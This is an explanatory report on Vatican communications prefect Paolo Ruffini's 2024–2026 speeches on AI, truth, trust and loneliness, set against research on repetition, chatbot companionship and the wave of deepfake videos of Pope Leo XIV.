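# Paolo Ruffini on artificial intelligence, truth and deepfakes

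## Who is Paolo Ruffini, and in what role did he speak about AI?

Paolo Ruffini is an Italian journalist who was prefect, or head, of the Vatican's Dicastery for Communication from July 2018 until the end of October 2026. The dicastery is the department that runs the media of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. Between 2024 and 2026 he gave a series of speeches on artificial intelligence to journalists, bishops and Catholic media workers. He argued that AI-generated content endangers truth, trust and human relationships, and that the responsibility lies with people, not machines.

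Ruffini was born in Palermo in 1956, took a degree in law and became a professional journalist in 1979, according to his Vatican News (2018) biography. He worked for the newspapers Il Mattino in Naples and Il Messaggero in Rome, then in radio at the state broadcaster Rai. He later ran the national television channels Rai 3 and La7 and, from 2014, the Italian bishops' station, TV2000. Pope Francis named him prefect on 5 July 2018. Bishops and cardinals usually hold such posts, and Ruffini was the first layperson to lead a major Vatican department, according to the National Catholic Reporter article *Francis picks journalist as new communications czar*.

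Ruffini left because he reached the retirement age of 70. He told his staff in a letter that he would "pass the baton", according to *Pope Leo XIV appoints lay woman to oversee Vatican Media* (Independent Catholic News). In June 2026 Pope Leo XIV chose María Montserrat Alvarado, the head of the American Catholic broadcaster EWTN's news division, to succeed him as prefect. She took over on 1 November, according to the Associated Press story *Pope introduces new communications chief who shows a more informal approach* (Newsday, 2026). News outlets do not appear to have carried anything by Ruffini on AI since then.

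### The department and the World Day

Ruffini's department runs the website Vatican News, Vatican Radio, the newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, the photo and video services, the press office, a publishing house, a printing press and a film archive. It also develops the theological and pastoral side of the Church's work in communication. Ruffini therefore talked about AI both as a media executive whose newsrooms had to deal with it and as an official whose job included thinking about what communication is for. His speeches do not rank as Church teaching, though. A pope can teach with authority in an encyclical, a formal letter to the whole Church, whereas a prefect who addresses a media conference explains and applies what the pope has written.

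Newsday reported that Vatican financial officials objected to the department's budget and staffing, and that journalists complained it answered their questions slowly or not at all. The journalists' complaint is somewhat at odds with Ruffini's talk of the right to be informed, although Newsday attributed the problem to a habit of secrecy across the Holy See rather than to him in particular.

Much of what Ruffini said about AI starts from the World Day of Social Communications, the Catholic Church's annual day on the media. It is the only such day created by the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, according to ZENIT's *'Artificial Intelligence Cannot Replace Wisdom Of The Heart', Pope Francis* (2024). The Vatican traditionally announces the theme on 29 September. The pope's message follows on 24 January, the feast of Francis de Sales, patron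 saint of journalists, and most dioceses observe the day on the Sunday before Pentecost. Francis devoted his 2024 message to AI, and Leo XIV did the same in 2026.

### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Synthetic media are text, images, sound or video that AI has made or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive, so a computer-generated voice reading the weather counts. A deepfake is a type of synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something that person never said or did. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. It does not have to involve AI, and an old photograph with a false caption can be disinformation.

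Church texts use these words more loosely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his message for the 2024 World Day, Francis (2024) described deepfakes as images that look "perfectly plausible but false" and audio that uses a person's voice to say things that person never said. By that description, an invented street scene with no real person in it would count as a deepfake. Francis also mentioned that he had been a target himself.

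### His appearances on AI

- 21 June 2024, Atlanta: keynote to North American Catholic journalists, on which Watkins reported in *Dr. Ruffini* (2024).
- 27 June 2024, the Vatican: opening remarks at a conference on AI and communication, which Raviart and Merlo covered in *The algorithm at the service of humankind*.
- 5 August 2024, Lipa City, Philippines: recorded speech to a convention of over 300 Catholic communicators, the subject of a report by April, Lagarde and Saludes (2024), *Dr. Ruffini*.
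- 26 August 2024, Manaus, Brazil: video message in Spanish to the Church assembly of the Amazon region, with a summary in L'Osservatore Romano's *We need a communication based on humanity* (2024).
- 23 November 2024, Bangalore: address at the launch of India's first national Catholic media conference, from the account by Bordoni, in *Prefect of Vatican Communications*.
- 9–10 October 2025, Rome: keynote at the conference of MINDS International, a network of news agencies, with a report on the Vietnamese site Nhịp Cầu Tâm Giao, *Ruffini* (2025).
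- 10 December 2025, Hong Kong: keynote to Asian bishops on AI and the Church, with the fullest summary in Radio Veritas Asia's *At Hong Kong Bishops' Meet, Vatican Official Warns of AI's Human Risks* (2025).
- May 2026: Salamanca, Spain.
- 21 May 2026, Rome: conference on AI at the Pontifical Urbaniana University, which Ruffini and Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça were to introduce, according to the notice in the Holy See Press Office's *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*.

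Most of these audiences were Catholic. The news agencies in Rome were the clearest exception, and the Vatican conferences also drew outsiders. A deputy head of Italy's cybersecurity agency and a theoretical physicist spoke at the June 2024 conference.

### How closely he follows the popes

Ruffini followed the popes very closely when he spoke about AI, and he did so openly. In Hong Kong he cited Francis, Leo XIV and Romano Guardini, the Catholic philosopher whose letters on technology Francis had quoted in his 2024 message. Some of Ruffini's sentences are near copies of sentences in that message.

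| Subject | Francis, January 2024 | Ruffini | Ruffini's words as given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media workers | How to "safeguard professionalism and the dignity of workers" | How to "protect professionals and workers in the media" (June 2024) | Raviart and Merlo |
| Wisdom | "Such wisdom cannot be sought from machines" | "true wisdom cannot come from machines and algorithms" (December 2025) | Radio Veritas Asia |
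| The old temptation | "to become like God without God" | "to be like God" (December 2025) | Radio Veritas Asia |
| Inequality | "new castes based on access to information" | "new classes based on informational dominance" (November 2024) | Bordoni |
| Loneliness | No matching line | AI may "increase the loneliness of those who are already lonely" (August 2024) | April and colleagues |

In his line on inequality, Ruffini spoke of dominance, meaning who controls information, where Francis had written of access, meaning who can get it. In Bangalore he named the means of control as owning the algorithms and extracting data from "the inexhaustible mine of our lives". The change from access to dominance may be a difference of translation rather than a correction of the pope. Francis's message also exists in Italian, as *Intelligenza artificiale e sapienza del cuore* (Francis, 2024), and Ruffini,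 an Italian speaker, may well have worked from that version and chosen "dominance" as his own translation. Francis had already feared that "a select few" might condition what everyone else thinks, and that AI would reduce individuals to data. Ruffini added the image of the mine and said more plainly that somebody owns it.

Ruffini's focus on loneliness is more likely to be his own. Francis wrote in his message that information cannot be separated from "living relationships", and he worried about echo chambers, but he did not mention lonely people, whom Ruffini put at the centre. Ruffini told the Philippine convention that the fundamental question was whether AI would strengthen relationships and communities or take away "the warmth that only in-person communication can provide". He had made a similar point in Atlanta in June and made it again in Bangalore in November. Francis often spoke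 and wrote about technology elsewhere, so Ruffini may have had another papal text in mind.

Two years later, Leo XIV took up the theme of relationships in his own message, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026). He began from the claim that faces and voices are sacred because they make each person unrepeatable, and warned that AI systems now simulate them, along with empathy and friendship. He criticised social media algorithms that reward quick emotion, chatbots so "affectionate" and constantly available that they can shape a person's feelings, and the control of AI by "a handful of companies". He asked for an alliance with the technology based on responsibility, cooperation and education, rather than an end to innovation. He also demanded clear labels on AI-generated content, protection for the work of journalists, regulation, and the teaching of AI literacy, which is the ability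 to understand how AI systems produce and select content and to judge that content. In May 2026 he returned to the subject at much greater length in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026).

Ruffini told the Philippine convention in August 2024 that the basic question "is not about machines, but about humans". Leo made a similar point in January 2026, when he wrote that the question at heart is not what machines can do "but what we can and will be able to achieve". Both statements are close to the Guardini passage in Francis's message, according to which technical problems have no solution "except by starting from our humanity", so it would be rash to conclude that the pope borrowed from his prefect.

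Otherwise, Ruffini mostly added a journalist's way of putting things. He told the news agencies in Rome that truth depends on facts and trust on truth, and that without all three there is no shared reality. This formula is not papal, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa had used nearly the same one in her 2021 Nobel lecture. His vocabulary for the technology was also blunter than the popes'. Francis had called the word "intelligence" potentially misleading and preferred "machine learning". Ruffini said in Hong Kong that intelligence "cannot be artificial" and that what people call AI is calculation, or "a statistical gamble". The first of these claims is more about what a word means than about what the software can do. He also used examples from outside the papal texts, including the computer scientist Ken Thompson on the difficulty of trusting code that one did not entirely write, and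 Cardinal Carlo Maria Martini on the slowness of divine communication. He usually gave his listeners a task, such as building a common platform, in Bangalore, where Catholic communicators could share stories and work together.

The popes were more specific about policy than Ruffini. Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI, and Leo called for labelling. Ruffini's Philippine speech, in the version April and colleagues gave, contains only a general appeal: "We need rules, we need ethics".

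### What survives of the speeches

That last comparison is a little unfair to Ruffini, because the popes' messages are available in full, while most of his speeches are available only as news summaries of a few hundred words. These summaries quote some sentences and paraphrase the rest, so they could easily have left out a proposal he made in one paragraph.

Many of the summaries also come from people who worked for him. Vatican News published the reports from Atlanta, Bangalore and the June 2024 conference, and L'Osservatore Romano published the one on Manaus. Both belonged to his department. The Philippine report came from an outside Catholic agency, LiCAS News, but Vatican News carried it, with a note that Ruffini's department was its parent organisation. There is no reason to think that these reporters misquoted him, but they did not press him, and the accounts of Atlanta, Lipa City,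 Bangalore and Hong Kong include no questions or objections from the audience.

Several of the reports go back to one original, so counting them does not help much. For the MINDS speech, Zeale, a Catholic news service, took its quotation from a Vatican News article of 10 October 2025. OSV News, in *Communications must always defend, guarantee, share the truth, pope says*, independently confirmed that Ruffini was a guest speaker there, but not what he argued. On Hong Kong, *Act to safeguard humanity from AI risks, Vatican official says*, published in the diocesan paper, the Sunday Examiner, credits its quotations to Radio Veritas Asia. The exact wording is therefore somewhat uncertain. In the Philippine report, Ruffini says that only "in-person communication" can provide warmth, while the Indian report refers to the warmth of "true communication". Ruffini may have changed his text between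 August and November, or the reporters may have heard or translated it differently. The two versions differ in meaning, since a telephone call could be true communication without being in person.

In September 2025, while he was in charge, his department said in a press release, *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (Dicastery for Communication, 2025), that AI tools "cannot replace the uniquely human capacities for empathy, ethics and moral responsibility". This is very like what he had told the Filipinos about things that technology cannot replace, but the press release is an institutional text and does not count as a quotation from him.

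Ruffini wrote at least one piece on the subject himself. In 2024 the publisher Scholé published a book of commentaries on Francis's message, edited by Vincenzo Corrado and Stefano Pasta. The newspaper Avvenire listed Ruffini among the book's eighteen contributors when it printed part of the chapter by the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2024).

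## Why does he say that truth depends on trust and human relationships?

Ruffini made his clearest argument about truth and trust in a keynote in Rome on 10 October 2025 to the 26 news agencies of MINDS International, which include Reuters, AP and AFP. According to a Vatican News report reposted by Nhịp Cầu Tâm Giao, he said that without facts there is no truth, without truth there is no trust, and without all three there is no shared reality. He added that there can then be no journalism or democracy.

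Suppose a town council votes seven to four to close a school. The vote is a fact, and a truthful article reports it along with the reasons the councillors gave. If readers who missed the meeting trust the article, the town has a shared reality. Angry parents and relieved taxpayers can then argue about whether the council was right, because neither side denies that it voted. If half the town thinks the vote never happened, residents have no common starting point for that argument.

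Ruffini's wording is almost entirely that of Maria Ressa, who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler. He probably took it from *Jubilee of the World of Communications* (Ressa, 2025), a speech she gave to media workers at the Vatican on 25 January 2025, nine months before his keynote. She used the same sequence there and thanked his department for bringing the audience together, so he very probably heard her or read her text. She also made shared reality depend on all three elements, as Ruffini later did. In her *Nobel Lecture* (2021), where she said she had been repeating the formula for five years, she made it depend on trust alone.

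The Vatican News summary does not mention Ressa, but Ruffini may have credited her in the full speech. He used the formula differently than she did. Ressa blamed the business model of the large technology companies and called for accountability from those who control public information. Ruffini, speaking to editors and agency managers, talked about what journalists should do.

### What he asked of journalists

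He asked the agencies to "build a relationship of trust" with their readers. This meant doing cultural work, promoting literacy at all levels, and recovering the idea of news as a common good. He wanted good journalism to offer people a real alternative to manipulated information.

Ruffini had described news as a good that belongs to everyone a year before Leo XIV became pope. In *Arte e comunicazione per promuovere il cambiamento*, he told artists, photographers and journalists at the Vatican that information and art are both public goods and that people need a reliable system which neither sells nor buys them (Ruffini, 2024). Leo also called information "a public good" when he received the MINDS delegates the day before Ruffini's keynote (Catholic News Agency, 2025). UNESCO had already made the phrase the theme of World Press Freedom Day in 2021.

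In Atlanta in June 2024, he told Catholic journalists that more and more people avoid the news because it is so negative, so Catholic media should change "the narrative towards hope" and connect people with hopeful stories, according to Watkins. This is in some tension with his advice to the agencies. An editor who picks stories because they are hopeful can get every fact right and still give readers too favourable a picture of the world, and readers who notice may trust the paper less. Ruffini would probably answer that the usual selection is already skewed towards bad news.

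His advice to the agencies also seems to reverse his formula, because it begins with trust, while the formula puts trust after truth. The two are consistent if one separates what makes trust deserved from how people learn things. A newspaper deserves trust because it reports truthfully, but its readers cannot check most of what it prints, so they learn the truth by trusting somebody. This is probably the best interpretation of the idea that truth depends on trust. The council's vote took place whatever anyone believes, but most of the town can only learn of it from other people.

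### Does trust need truth?

Every successful fraud depends on trust in something false, so "no trust without truth" is wrong if taken literally. It is much easier to defend if "trust" means deserved trust, but then it is nearly a definition and can't help an editor predict whether readers will stay or leave.

Ruffini was warning that journalism and democracy could fail, so he also needs the causal claim that falsehood reduces trust over time. This is plausible, but trust also falls for other reasons. Ressa described how the Philippine government attacked journalists' credibility, with an average of 90 hate messages an hour aimed at her. That campaign didn't depend on her reporting being false. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul et al., 2025) links falling trust to people's growing perception that mainstream news contains misinformation, and that perception can be mistaken. According to the research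 review in *Echoes of Doubt*, people encounter misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed, while public concern about it is fairly high.

All of this is consistent with the formula, under which truth is necessary for trust but may not be sufficient. It does suggest that newsrooms won't win readers back through accuracy alone.

Distrust may also come first and create an audience for falsehood. Rasul et al. cite earlier research in which people sceptical of the mainstream media turned to alternative channels. An essay from the Annenberg School for Communication, on a seminar about media and diplomacy, proposes treating misinformation as a symptom of a deeper malaise. This objection weakens Ruffini's formula more than his remedy, since the missing element would be a relationship with readers.

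### A lie repeated millions of times

Ruffini also told the agencies that "if you repeat a lie millions of times, it becomes a fact". Ressa had said nearly the same in January. Both speakers are best understood as talking about making people believe that lies are facts, which was the subject of Ressa's next sentence. Taken literally, the remark would contradict the rest of the argument, which depends on facts being true whatever people think of them.

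Psychologists have good evidence for the milder claim. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements, some true and some false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for new ones. The usual explanation for this "illusory truth effect" is that a familiar sentence takes less effort to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

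Knowing the facts only partly protects people from believing a repeated falsehood. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants already knew. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found in 2018 that people rated a false news headline as more accurate if they had seen it once before, but repetition did not make an absurd claim, such as that the earth is a perfect square, more believable.

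So Ruffini was right that repeating a lie makes people more likely to believe it, but wrong about how many repetitions it takes. In experiments published in 2021, Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber repeated statements up to 27 times. Belief rose most at the second exposure, and later repetitions added less and less. Millions of repetitions matter because they reach millions of people, each of whom needs to hear the lie only a few times. The increases in these experiments were also modest shifts on a rating scale, far short of making everyone accept a lie. Repetition makes true statements more believable too, so journalists have some reason to keep repeating them after they stop being news.

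### What happened when a newspaper showed its readers AI fakes

If falsehood destroys trust and lost trust destroys journalism, readers who learn how convincing AI fakes have become should read newspapers less. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this prediction in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025). They worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich daily that has used the slogan "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." Felix Hagemeister, one of the four researchers, works for the newspaper.

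Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the paper invited subscribers by email, and a small share of website visitors by pop-up window, to take a short quiz. The researchers randomly assigned the 17,199 people who took it to one of two versions. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify the AI-generated image in each pair. The control group saw real news pictures and had to name the countries they came from. People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, against 88% in the control group.

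Afterwards the AI group was more worried about disinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers vary). Its trust in each news outlet and platform in the survey was lower by around 0.05 standard deviations, and a combined index of trust fell by about 0.1. Campante and colleagues showed in slides from July 2026 that trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself fell by about 0.02 points from 2.91, on a scale with a maximum of 3. The newspaper had published nothing false in the meantime, but its readers had learned that they could not tell real pictures from fakes.

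These readers then visited the paper more often. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the control group in the first three days, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the second week. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of readers who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, which meant roughly a third fewer cancellations. The researchers estimated that this was worth €456,000 a year to the paper.

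They explain the result with a simple model. Readers want accurate signals about the world, but each outlet's signal contains some noise. Generative AI adds noise Δ to an ordinary outlet's signal, while a trustworthy outlet that checks its pictures can limit the increase to αΔ, where α lies between 0 and 1. Both outlets become noisier, so trust in both falls. But the trustworthy outlet's advantage grows by (1 − α)Δ, and if α is small enough, more people want it even though they trust it less than before.

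The experiment mostly supports Ruffini's view. It supports his advice to the agencies, since the outlets that benefit should be those that have earned a reputation, but the last link in his formula seems weaker, because a small loss of trust did not harm the newspaper. However, about 94% of the participants already subscribed, and they trusted the newspaper almost as much as the scale allowed, so the experiment is about keeping loyal readers. It provides little evidence about people who trust no newspaper, and it doesn't fit easily with the idea of news as a common good, since the benefit was the loyalty of paying customers.

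The effect on attitudes may also have been temporary. When Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, they found no significant effect on either concern or trust. The sample was large enough to detect a rise in concern like the one in 2025, so the lack of one is some evidence that this effect had faded. Perhaps people already knew by then that fakes are hard to spot. The sample was too small to detect a fall in trust as slight as the earlier one.

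### Communication as encounter

By relationships, Ruffini usually meant more than the tie between a newspaper and its subscribers. *Festival di Rieti, Ruffini* (Raviart, 2022) reported his remarks at a Church festival in Italy under the headline "To communicate is to build relationships". In his message to the Amazon assembly in August 2024, he traced the word "communication" to the Latin *cum munus*, which he explained as a mutual gift that arises from "speaking, listening and understanding the other", according to L'Osservatore Romano. If communication is a gift between people, then transmitting information does not amount to communication, however accurate the information is.

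This is why he kept asking whether AI would bring people together or make lonely people lonelier. He had raised a similar worry in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Speaking to an association of Catholic communicators, he reminded them that online networks often define themselves by opposition to outsiders, a point he took from Pope Francis. The Southern Cross, in *Vatican* (2022), ran the speech under a headline about people who are hyper-connected and alone. He later applied this argument about social media to AI.

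In Atlanta, Ruffini said that the outcome would depend on how people chose to use AI. In Bangalore, he called AI potentially very useful and told his listeners to become "more mature as human beings" as they used it. According to April and colleagues, he told the Philippine convention that technology cannot replace freedom, the "miracle of encounter", the surprise of the unexpected, or love that asks for nothing back. Each of these depends on another person who could have acted differently.

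Ruffini sounded more worried in Hong Kong in December 2025, when he told the Asian bishops that AI can isolate people and limit their ability to meet the "other". He said that AI-generated texts, images and music put the value of time and relationships at risk. He defended slowness as a source of depth and asked his audience to distinguish between *chronos* and *kairos*, the Greek words for time as the clock measures it and for the right or decisive moment. Radio Veritas Asia summarised him as saying that true efficiency lies in drawing the deepest human meaning from the time one has, rather than in doing more in less time. De Carvalho (2026) reported in *Analyzing AI's impact on media, communities and inequalities* that he warned in May 2026 against letting automated systems programme even the way people communicate with one another.

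Slowness is easier to recommend to bishops than to news agencies, because agencies sell speed. Ressa told her Vatican audience that lies spread six times faster than truth on social media, citing a 2018 MIT study. If so, an agency that takes its time will often publish after a lie has spread. It can still use the extra hour to check its facts, and the newspaper experiment suggests that some readers will value this. But Ruffini recommended slowness more for depth and attention than for verification, and his argument applies better to a conversation or a prayer than to a news wire.

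### Chatbots and loneliness

Ruffini's claim about loneliness is easier to test, at least where people use chatbots for company, and some of the results go against it. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days they were less lonely than the control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so the chatbot did not cause the whole decline. The analysis excluded participants who did not complete all seven days. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers also found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than YouTube, video games or social media.

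In a passage about consumerism published by New City Philippines, Ruffini said that only a connection based on love can make people less lonely. If he meant how people feel after a chat, these results contradict him. He could reply that he meant something that lasts, and he does mention lasting later in the same sentence. He could also say that a lonely person who feels better has still not met anybody. No experiment can refute that second reply, so it also gives no grounds for predicting that chatbot users will feel lonelier.

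Longer trials can test whether the relief lasts. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, in groups that differed in the type of conversation and in whether they typed or spoke. According to the summary in *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, use was associated with less loneliness, but also with less socialising and more dependence on the chatbot, especially among those who chatted longest. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show how the same people would have fared without it. Participants also chose how long to chat beyond the five minutes, and those who were already withdrawing from other people may have chatted more for that reason.

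Two trials with better comparison groups found no benefit. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 participants either chatted daily with the companion app Replika or played word games for 21 days. The chatbot made no overall difference to loneliness or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). It also did no overall harm, and the word games were more habit-forming.

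The other trial is the most useful one for judging Ruffini's view, because it compared a chatbot with a human being. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, the chatbot had done no better than the journal, and only the students who had texted another person reported less loneliness, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

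This result is striking support for the idea that the human being on the other end matters. It also fits the Bangalore version of his sentence about warmth, which refers to "true communication", but not the Lipa City version, which refers to "in-person communication". The students were strangers and they were typing, so if their loneliness eased, physical presence cannot be essential.

The evidence over longer periods is weaker because researchers have mostly observed people's habits instead of assigning them. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt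 less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* noted that the researchers called their analysis exploratory and urged caution.

The most worrying findings concern people with little human support. Users with small social networks who looked to AI companions for emotional support had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The literature review in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) also links heavy, emotionally dependent use to less human contact and more loneliness, particularly among people without strong human support, though it notes that a companion can relieve loneliness in the moment. These findings fit the concern Ruffini expressed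 in August 2024, which was for "those who are already lonely" rather than users in general. It is still uncertain how much of the harm comes from the chatbot, since people with few friends may already feel worse and turn to a chatbot for that reason.

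## What do deepfakes and disinformation show about his warning?

Ruffini's recorded remarks on deepfakes are brief. In his Hong Kong keynote in December 2025, he named them alongside unverifiable sources, algorithmic filtering and the hidden ways platforms decide what people see. He warned that people could become prisoners of "filter bubbles" that serve commercial or ideological interests rather than truth. Radio Veritas Asia paraphrased all this in two sentences, and Vatican News' *Hong Kong* (2025) covered it in about as many. By then his own staff had spent seven months fighting fake videos of Pope Leo XIV. Neither account reports that he mentioned those videos, though he may have.

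At the conference in Rome on 21 May 2026, Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the Vatican's department for culture and education, said that when a deepfake uses someone's face to present words that person never spoke, "it is the very grammar of the human encounter that is altered". Ruffini spoke at the same event, but National Catholic Register's *Vatican Warns That AI 'Deepfakes' Threaten the Human Experience* (2026) quotes him on knowledge. He said the greatest danger was "passively accepting the idea that knowledge no longer belongs to us".

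Ruffini listed worries about deepfakes and platforms but did not develop them into a full argument. The worries are specific enough to check, and his department had first-hand experience of the first one.

### The fake speech to Burkina Faso

Leo became pope on 8 May 2025. On 17 May a YouTube channel called Pan African Dreams posted a 36-minute video in which he appears to read an English message to Ibrahim Traoré, the army captain who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. The speech praises Traoré and denounces colonialism and the plunder of Africa's resources. Two days later the video had nearly a million views, according to CNA's *Fact check* (2025). One viewer called the speech "What I've been waiting for a pope to say all my life", and hundreds of other comments were similar.

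The makers started with real footage of Leo's audience with journalists on 12 May, where he spoke in Italian, defended press freedom and asked for responsibility in the use of AI. They replaced his voice with a synthetic one and altered his lip movements to match the new words. Vatican News' *Fake message to President of Burkina Faso attributed to Pope* (2025) called this technique "morphing". Images of the pope repeat, and he holds the same two sheets of paper for the whole 36 minutes, presumably because the makers had too little footage for such a long speech.

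Journalists exposed the video mainly by finding the original. The German broadcaster DW traced the footage with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online (*Fact check*, 2025). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact matched a moment when Leo shuffles his papers and looks up, which comes 13 minutes into the real recording and about ten minutes into the fake (*Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake*, 2025). The official English transcript of the real speech doesn't mention Africa.

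The audio also suggested that the clip was a deepfake. Dominic Lees, an expert on generative AI at the University of Reading, told Full Fact that people often use background music to mask a poor voice clone, and that the voice had none of the echo of a real room. The voice also pronounced Traoré's name differently in successive sentences and did not have Leo's accent, according to OSV News' *Vatican warns about fake pope quotes, videos*. Full Fact called the clip only "very likely" a deepfake because a voice actor could have recorded the words, but Leo did not give the speech in either case.

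Viewers could have learned most of this from YouTube. The channel described the video as "a work of fiction", and a label marked its sound or images as altered or generated. But the disclaimer came after a long block of text and did not appear when the video was shared elsewhere. A Facebook page called Ghanaba News shared the clip with a caption saying that the pope "speaks truth". The 36-minute video may therefore have started as badly labelled fiction and become disinformation when somebody else passed it off as real.

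### Hundreds of accounts

The Traoré video was one of the first of many. By September 2025 the Dicastery for Communication had reported hundreds of accounts, mostly on YouTube, according to CNA's *Vatican struggles against spread of 'deepfake' images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025). Some videos used Leo's voice and others used his translators' voices. Leo said that an acquaintance who saw AI-generated pictures of him falling down a flight of stairs had asked whether he was all right.

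The department said in its August 2025 newsletter that it received "dozens of reports every day" about fake accounts, and that it was "impossible to publicly refute each and every one of them". In April 2026, *Popes and bishops created with deepfake technology abound* (Heatherington, 2026) quoted the newsletter's figure without its date. The department does not seem to have published a newer figure.

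Most of the fakes that CNA found on YouTube had no more than a few hundred views, but a 25-minute video about the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk drew over 445,000 in a week. The largest numbers come from AFP's June 2025 investigation, *AI-generated Pope sermons flood video-sharing platforms*. One Spanish-language TikTok video, in which Leo seemed to preach about supportive women, had 9.6 million views. Another fake had 32.9 million and fooled people even though it carried an AI label. No video on the pope's official Instagram page had more than 6 million views.

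The platforms acted when journalists reported accounts to them. AFP showed YouTube 26 channels that posted mostly AI-generated papal content, and YouTube closed 17 of them and stopped six more from earning money through its partner programme. TikTok removed 11 accounts with a combined 1.3 million followers. Both companies already required labels on realistic synthetic videos, so their own checks had evidently missed a lot.

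The department's main advice was to look up any supposed papal statement on the Vatican's websites: "If it is not there, it is most probably a fake." It also said it wanted to invest in media literacy, which Ruffini often recommended.

The fakes continued and spread to other clergy. Heatherington described a video in which a bishop drives armed immigration agents away from a church. Many other videos used the same script, word for word, with different invented bishops. Impostors also copied the profile of Rafael Capó, a priest and bodybuilder in Miami, and asked his followers for money. When Leo was in hospital in October 2026, AI-made pictures appeared to show him in his room, as Famiglia Cristiana's *Il Papa della Magnifica Humanitas in ospedale e quelle foto* (2026) reported.

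That autumn a Russian influence campaign called Matrioska put out false video reports about the pope and the protests in Europe. Two imitated AFP, one of the agencies Ruffini had addressed in Rome, and a third imitated the newspaper Corriere della Sera. One claimed that striking Muslim pupils had attacked Leo's motorcade in France and that he had cut his visit short. IDMO's *La Russia diffonde notizie false sul Papa per screditare i leader europei* (2026) reports that he finished the visit as planned. The fact-checkers did not establish that AI had made the videos. The case still fits Ruffini's argument about trust quite well, because using AFP's logo helps a forger only if people trust AFP.

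### A reporter who does not exist

Nataša Govekar, the theological-pastoral director of Ruffini's dicastery, gave the best illustration of his second worry, unverifiable sources. On 4 August 2026, she told a congress of Catholic communicators in Kigali, Rwanda, about "Nicola Andrizzi", whom a website presented as a journalist covering the Italian province of Trento. Andrizzi does not exist, and Govekar is quoted in LiCAS News' *AI content farms are eroding journalism and democracy, Vatican official warns* as calling him "a command line sent to the chatbot by an automated system".

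Readers can't phone Andrizzi, check his record or hold him to a correction, even if the articles under that name are accurate. He isn't a deepfake, since no real person's face or voice is involved. Govekar said more than 3,800 sites produce news entirely with AI and without human oversight, and argued that they take advertising money away from investigative journalism. Her argument is more economic than Ruffini's, and it doesn't depend on anyone believing a false story, because a site that fills search results with passable local news can still leave a real reporter in Trento without an income.

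### How well people spot fakes

The comments under the papal videos show that some viewers were fooled, but not what share. Experiments give a better idea. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants judged 390 real videos and 390 deepfakes. They correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, and felt equally confident about both. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 people on videos with sound and found a lower accuracy of 63%. When the same people judged the videos again after learning the right answers, their accuracy rose to 68%. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

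Fake still pictures are harder to detect. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake faces and found that untrained people often did little better than chance at identifying high-quality ones. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers in 2024 and found an average detection accuracy of about 55% across images, video, sound and text, compared with 50% for guessing. Brief training helps only modestly, according to the summary of their work in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026).

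More encouragingly, two studies found that people can still recognise many deepfakes. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), human evaluators did better than the automated detectors. They missed about three fakes in ten, but 98.9% of what they flagged was fake. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a small study of 24 people, participants had to say whether a speaker really was the named person. They were right 81% of the time overall and 73% of the time on fake videos.

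These scores probably overstate how well ordinary viewers spot fakes. Participants know that they are looking for fakes, while people outside a study get no such warning, as *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) points out. The test videos can also be old. Both collections that Hashmi and colleagues used date from before 2022, and fakes have improved a great deal since then.

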